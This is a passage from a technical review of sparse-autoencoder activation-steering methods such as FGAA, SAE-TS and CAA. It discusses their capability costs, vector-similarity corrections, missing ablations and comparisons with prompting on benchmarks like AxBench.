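Yang and colleagues also have evidence against the noise explanation. They found similar small gains on MMLU with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, but the gains disappeared or turned into losses when they reversed the steering vectors. Random noise should help about equally in either direction. They suggest that the concept in the vector interacts with the ability being tested. They steered at layer 20 and didn't test FGAA, so this doesn't establish what happened in Soo and colleagues' experiment, but it does make the absence of a rise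 poor evidence of precision.

#### A similar method at full strength

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. Like FGAA, Auto Steer uses contrasting examples to find several SAE features for a behaviour. It then sets each feature's strength automatically. The researchers used it to steer Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, and had the models answer 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning.

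On the 8B model, accuracy fell from 64% without steering to 46% with Auto Steer. It was 66% when the prompt asked for the same styles instead. Auto Steer produced more of the wanted style than prompting, with an average rating of 3.34 out of 5 against 2.98, but coherence fell from 4.57 without steering to 2.24. The 70B model lost less accuracy, dropping from 86% to 73%. Unlike FGAA, Auto Steer changes the features directly and has no effect approximator to favour directions with fewer side effects, so FGAA might reduce accuracy and coherence less for the same amount of steering.

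Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30. Incoherent answers were wrong more often, but many coherent answers were also wrong. A coherence rating like the one in the BCS is therefore a poor substitute for testing capabilities directly.

#### Steering within a capability budget

In a November 2026 study, Raj handled the trade-off more carefully by examining how strongly CAA can steer a model if the user will accept only a fixed loss of capability. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, both up and down in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gave 56 cases.

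For each case, Raj first picked a layer based on how well steering worked there, then chose the strength that changed behaviour most without losing more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy. This limit applied separately to MMLU, a science test and a common-sense test. A strength qualified only if even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval was within the limit on all three. If none qualified, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then froze the settings and checked them on new questions.

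| Budget | Cases with any steering | Still worked and stayed within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered cases still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures were failures to protect capabilities. Raj notes that some of these may reflect the cautious confidence bounds rather than real damage. The effects depended on the learned vectors, which produced an average gain in behaviour of 0.124, compared with about 0.001 for random vectors of the same length.

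Soo and colleagues' threshold of 50 is a rough estimate by comparison. Their MMLU subset has 285 questions, so a loss of 3 percentage points is about nine questions, which would be hard to see on a curve averaged over three goals. Raj used 1,500 MMLU questions to choose the settings and another 1,500 to check them. The threshold also probably doesn't carry over to other models, because it is the absolute length of the added vector, and the same length disturbs a model more if its residual stream vectors are shorter. For this reason, Raj also reports strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream. Soo and colleagues ran no capability tests on Gemma-2-9B, where FGAA's best scale for Conspiracy was 120.

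Even when steering stayed within the budget on the three protected tests, results on other tests got worse on average. With the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The maths result is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Even so, flat MMLU scores at scales below 50 are weak evidence that FGAA preserves skills like multi-step arithmetic.

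## What explains the gain, and where are the method's limits?

The scores give a rough estimate of how much each part of FGAA contributes. SAE steering and SAE-TS used the same hand-picked feature for each goal, so the gap between them comes from SAE-TS's effect approximator and bias term. FGAA shares those two parts and differs from SAE-TS only in which features it targets. On Gemma-2-2B, the average score rises from 0.140 with SAE steering to 0.365 with SAE-TS and 0.470 with FGAA. On Gemma-2-9B, it rises from 0.227 to 0.347 to 0.398. In both models, about 70% of the total rise comes from the effect approximator and bias term, which FGAA borrowed from Chalnev and colleagues. The rest comes from contrasting example texts to select features and from tuning n₁.

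This split is approximate because it depends on the order in which the parts are added. Contrast might contribute more or less with plain decoder vectors, but nobody has tested that combination on these nine goals.

### How similar are the vectors?

Soo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between FGAA's vectors and those of the other methods. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity with SAE-TS was 0.89 on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model. On the same two models, it was 0.23 and 0.26 with CAA, and 0.20 and 0.21 with SAE steering. They conclude that FGAA and SAE-TS arrive at similar solutions, even though FGAA usually targets several features and SAE-TS targets one.

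The figures for SAE-TS are misleadingly high, though, because both vectors contain the same bias term. Call the two target directions a₁ and a₂ and the bias direction d, all of length 1. Before the final rescaling, the two vectors are a₁ − d and a₂ − d. If both targets are orthogonal (at right angles) to d, each of these has length √2, and their cosine is

(a₁ − d)·(a₂ − d)/2 = (a₁·a₂ + 1)/2

So even two unrelated targets would get 0.5. A measured 0.89 means that the cosine between the targets is 0.78, which is an angle of about 38 degrees rather than the 27 degrees that 0.89 would suggest. On 9B, a measured 0.93 means that the cosine between the targets is 0.86.

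Soo and colleagues don't report the angle between the targets and the bias direction d, so the exact correction is unknown. The 0.89 would correspond to 0.85 if each target had a cosine of 0.3 with d, and to 0.72 if the cosine were −0.3. The targets are similar in all of these cases, but Soo and colleagues go too far in calling them "nearly parallel".

For CAA, the bias term probably has the opposite effect. CAA vectors don't contain it, so it makes FGAA's vectors less similar to them. If the CAA vector is also orthogonal to d, removing the bias term raises the cosine similarity on 2B from 0.23 to 0.32. That is still low, so the filters and the approximator must also change the direction a lot.

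FGAA doesn't always beat SAE-TS when their steering directions differ. The two directions were least similar for Praise on the 2B model (0.77), where FGAA had its biggest gain over SAE-TS. But similarity was also low for "Want to die" on the 9B model (0.80), and there the two methods got practically the same score.

### What the bias term may add

When Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with the negative bias term alone, coherence rose to 0.72 at a scale of 60, then dropped quickly. Random vectors had no effect at small scales and gradually lowered coherence at larger ones, so the rise is specific to the bias term's direction.

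One explanation is the judge's possible preference for proper nouns. The FGAA paper also suggests that steering in general may activate some features of incoherent text, which the bias term then suppresses.

FGAA seems to add the bias direction at close to its best strength. If the target and the bias direction are orthogonal, each contributes a component of length about 0.71 to the final unit vector. At a scale of 80, which worked best for Love on 2B, FGAA therefore adds a bias component of length about 57, close to the 60 at which coherence peaked.

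The rise in coherence alone is too small to explain much of FGAA's lead over CAA. But if the term counteracts the damage from steering, it could also allow stronger steering towards the target before the text becomes incoherent, and nobody has measured how much this improves the results. Part of FGAA's lead over CAA and SAE steering may therefore not come from its choice of features. This doesn't affect its lead over SAE-TS, because SAE-TS uses the same term.

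Another experiment by Chalnev and colleagues, which they call rotation steering, gives a hint about the approximator. They used M to compute a single rotation that turns decoder vectors into steering vectors, applied it to the chosen feature's decoder vector, and subtracted the usual bias term. This averaged 0.312 on the nine goals, compared with 0.129 for plain decoder vectors and 0.360 for SAE-TS. A rotation shared by all features and the bias term together therefore give about four-fifths of SAE-TS's gain over plain decoder vectors. The rotation's own share is unclear because they didn't test plain decoder vectors with the bias term subtracted.

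### The missing ablations

Soo and colleagues varied n₁, n₂ and the normalisation to see how much each mattered, but they didn't test the other parts of the method separately.

The easiest useful test would be to subtract the bias term from the CAA vectors, since the term is the same for every task. If CAA then performed nearly as well as FGAA, the case for working with features would be much weaker. Running FGAA without the density filter, and again without the BOS filter, would show whether each filter helps. Replacing Mt with a weighted sum of decoder vectors would show whether the approximator is still needed once contrast has picked several features.

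Two later papers contain something like this last version. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* includes a baseline called Diffmean, which picks the features whose mean activations differ most between positive and negative texts and combines their decoder vectors. The researchers compared it with CAA on three tasks: reducing toxic text, controlling sentiment, and handling conflicts between sources of knowledge. These are the success rates:

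| Task | CAA, Gemma-2-2B | Diffmean, Gemma-2-2B | CAA, Llama-2-7B | Diffmean, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 70.8% | 73.8% | 67.9% | 80.8% |
| Sentiment | 42.5% | 46.9% | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Knowledge conflicts | 60.3% | 58.5% | 63.6% | 68.5% |

On Gemma-2-2B, moving the contrast into feature space helped a little on two tasks and hurt slightly on the third. FGAA more than doubled CAA's average on the same model, which fits with most of the gain there coming from the approximator and the bias term. But moving the contrast into feature space gave much bigger gains on Llama, which is a reason for caution. The researchers also didn't test FGAA itself, and they used sets of 100 to 1,500 features, whereas FGAA keeps at most eight.

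Morise used a baseline called SAE-CAA, which was inspired by FGAA. It subtracts mean SAE activations, keeps the largest positive and negative differences, and adds up the matching decoder vectors. It has no density or BOS filter, no effect approximator and no bias term, so its results are weak evidence about full FGAA.

Morise tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 100 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The steering vectors came from 7,916 safe and 7,916 unsafe responses, and each method used ten features. A judge model rated the harmlessness of the answers from 0 to 5. Morise's method, which chooses features by how much they should shift the model towards the safe responses, scored 4.86. None of the other methods, including SAE-CAA, scored above 4.79. With 100 prompts and gaps this small, the ranking isn't very reliable.

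### What the feature labels tell a user

The main reason to call FGAA interpretable is that a person can read the labels of the features in the target vector. This is an advantage over CAA. The labels show what the user is asking for and reveal some mistakes, such as the conjunction feature in the target for love, but they don't show what the finished vector will do.

The conspiracy vector for Gemma-2-9B shows that feature labels can be an incomplete guide to the steered text. Soo and colleagues list seven positive features for it. The largest is about government, intelligence agencies and organised crime, and the second, almost as large, is about political correctness and liberal ideologies. Others concern corruption, power struggles and the word "the". Yet five of the six steered texts they print are about aliens, which none of the seven labels mentions. The steering worked, since these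 are conspiracy theories, but someone who had read only the labels would have expected the texts to be more about politics.

The mismatch has several causes. The labels describe what activates a feature, not what the model writes when that feature is raised. The approximator turns the list into a direction that can raise many features besides the targets. The bias term is the same whether the steering target is love, anger or conspiracy, and it isn't in the list. If the target and bias directions are orthogonal, this term contributes half of the vector's squared length.

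Deleting every feature with a strange label isn't a safe fix either. Morise found that only four of the ten most influential features the new method chose for the safety task had an obvious connection to safety or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", and Morise thinks they adjust the surrounding conversation. Some odd features in FGAA's lists could do the same, though others are probably confounders.

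The approximator already allows a better check, because it predicts how any vector will change all 16,384 features. A user could list the largest predicted changes, not just the requested ones. They could also generate text with the vector and measure the changes, as Chalnev and colleagues did for the month feature. Soo and colleagues report neither check for their vectors.

### Limits of the method and its tests

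FGAA can only steer toward concepts that the SAE represents. Using several features helps when the SAE splits a concept across them, but not when part of the concept has no feature. Soo and colleagues expect more trouble with abstract or nuanced behaviours. Rotation steering might help, because it can use a feature from any SAE trained on the same layer, including a larger one, but it did worse than SAE-TS on average and nobody has combined it with FGAA.

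Feature ranking is another weak point. In the neighbour-selection study, the researchers kept the first 50 of the top 100 features and replaced the rest with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100. They think one reason is that an SAE can split a concept into similar features, some of which get low scores despite being useful for steering. FGAA ranks features by the same kind of difference, so it could miss useful ones too.

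The best n₁ also varies from task to task, and Soo and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it. They searched for it by generating 240 texts per behaviour and having a judge model rate them. The search is small, but a user needs a way to score the behaviour before building the final vector.

The approximator takes much more compute. If each of the 50,000 training vectors for Gemma-2-2B got 896 texts of 32 tokens, as the month feature did, training required about 1.4 billion generated tokens. Every new model, layer or SAE also needs its own approximator. Later researchers have mostly worked without one. Morise estimates a vector's effect by passing it through the SAE's own decoder and encoder, which requires no generated text. The neighbour-selection method also needs no approximator and has been extended to Gemma 3 12B.

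The tests cover a narrow kind of steering. Chalnev and colleagues repeated their 2B experiments with "Surprisingly," in place of "I think" and got similar results, so the exact opening may not matter much. But a 33-token continuation from a base model can't show whether a model would stay on task through a long answer or a conversation. Soo and colleagues also didn't test any safety behaviours, though they name sycophancy, hallucination and refusal in chat models as the most promising next targets.

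The paper also doesn't compare FGAA with the most obvious alternative, asking for the behaviour in the prompt. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, but one could put the ten desired texts in front of "I think" and let the model continue. FGAA already needs those texts, so trying this would take almost no extra work.

### Later evidence on steering with SAEs

Prompting matters because it did best on Gemma 2 in AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published in the same month that FGAA appeared. They concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. AxBench is closer to ordinary use than the FGAA test. An instruction-tuned model answers a request while a method steers it towards an unrelated concept, and a judge scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three,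 so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The paper tested an SAE method that steers with one feature, but not FGAA or SAE-TS. The result therefore doesn't show that FGAA would fail, but it does set a standard that FGAA hasn't yet met.

Arad and colleagues reply that the problem is the choice of features, and that features with high output scores do steer well. Their comparison with other methods on AxBench is imperfect because they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge but copied the other methods' scores from the AxBench paper, which used an OpenAI model.

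Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a more recent defence of SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced machine-written labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at two layers, with 20 instructions and 20 possible strengths for each match.

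On several forums, these features scored about as well on AxBench as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. They still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting will be hard to match because the model was trained to respond to prompts, and they call feature steering "controlled damage".

The comparison with LoRA probably overstates how well SAEs perform. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE scores come from tags chosen because a feature already matched them. The new tags also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. In addition, Jørgensen and Hansen picked a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one for all of them. FGAA's task is harder because the user picks the behaviour first and the method has to find features for it.

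When Arad and colleagues stopped filtering features by output score, performance fell only modestly. With good labels, then, features chosen for the concept they detect can also be decent at producing it, at least for common topics at layers 17 and 32. FGAA uses layer 12, and Arad and colleagues found that features in earlier layers mostly act as detectors, so the approximator may matter more there.

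They also found that very sparse SAEs, which use only about ten features per token, weren't clearly better for steering. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) had found some correlation between SAEs' interpretability and their steering scores on AxBench, and it was strongest for sparse SAEs. It is therefore hard to say what kind of SAE would improve FGAA.

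*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) addresses the detection problem differently, by selecting features from the model's own generated output instead of from example texts. It keeps the features whose activity correlates with success on the task, which requires a way to score the outputs. This ties selection more closely to what the model does while writing, without an approximator. The method is an alternative to FGAA's first step and does not test it.

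Prompting doesn't always work better than steering. In Morise's main experiment, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had to write a question about a topic, and each method tried to make it one of seven types, such as a question about causes or alternatives. Morise's method beat a prompt on five of the seven. For questions about scope, it produced the right type 92.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the prompt. A simpler baseline, which picks features by contrast and uses the plain decoder, beat the prompt on four types when steering at layer 31. These comparisons favour the steering methods, since Morise reports their best result over many strengths. Still, some behaviours are evidently hard to describe in a prompt and easier to show with examples, and it would be useful to test FGAA on those.
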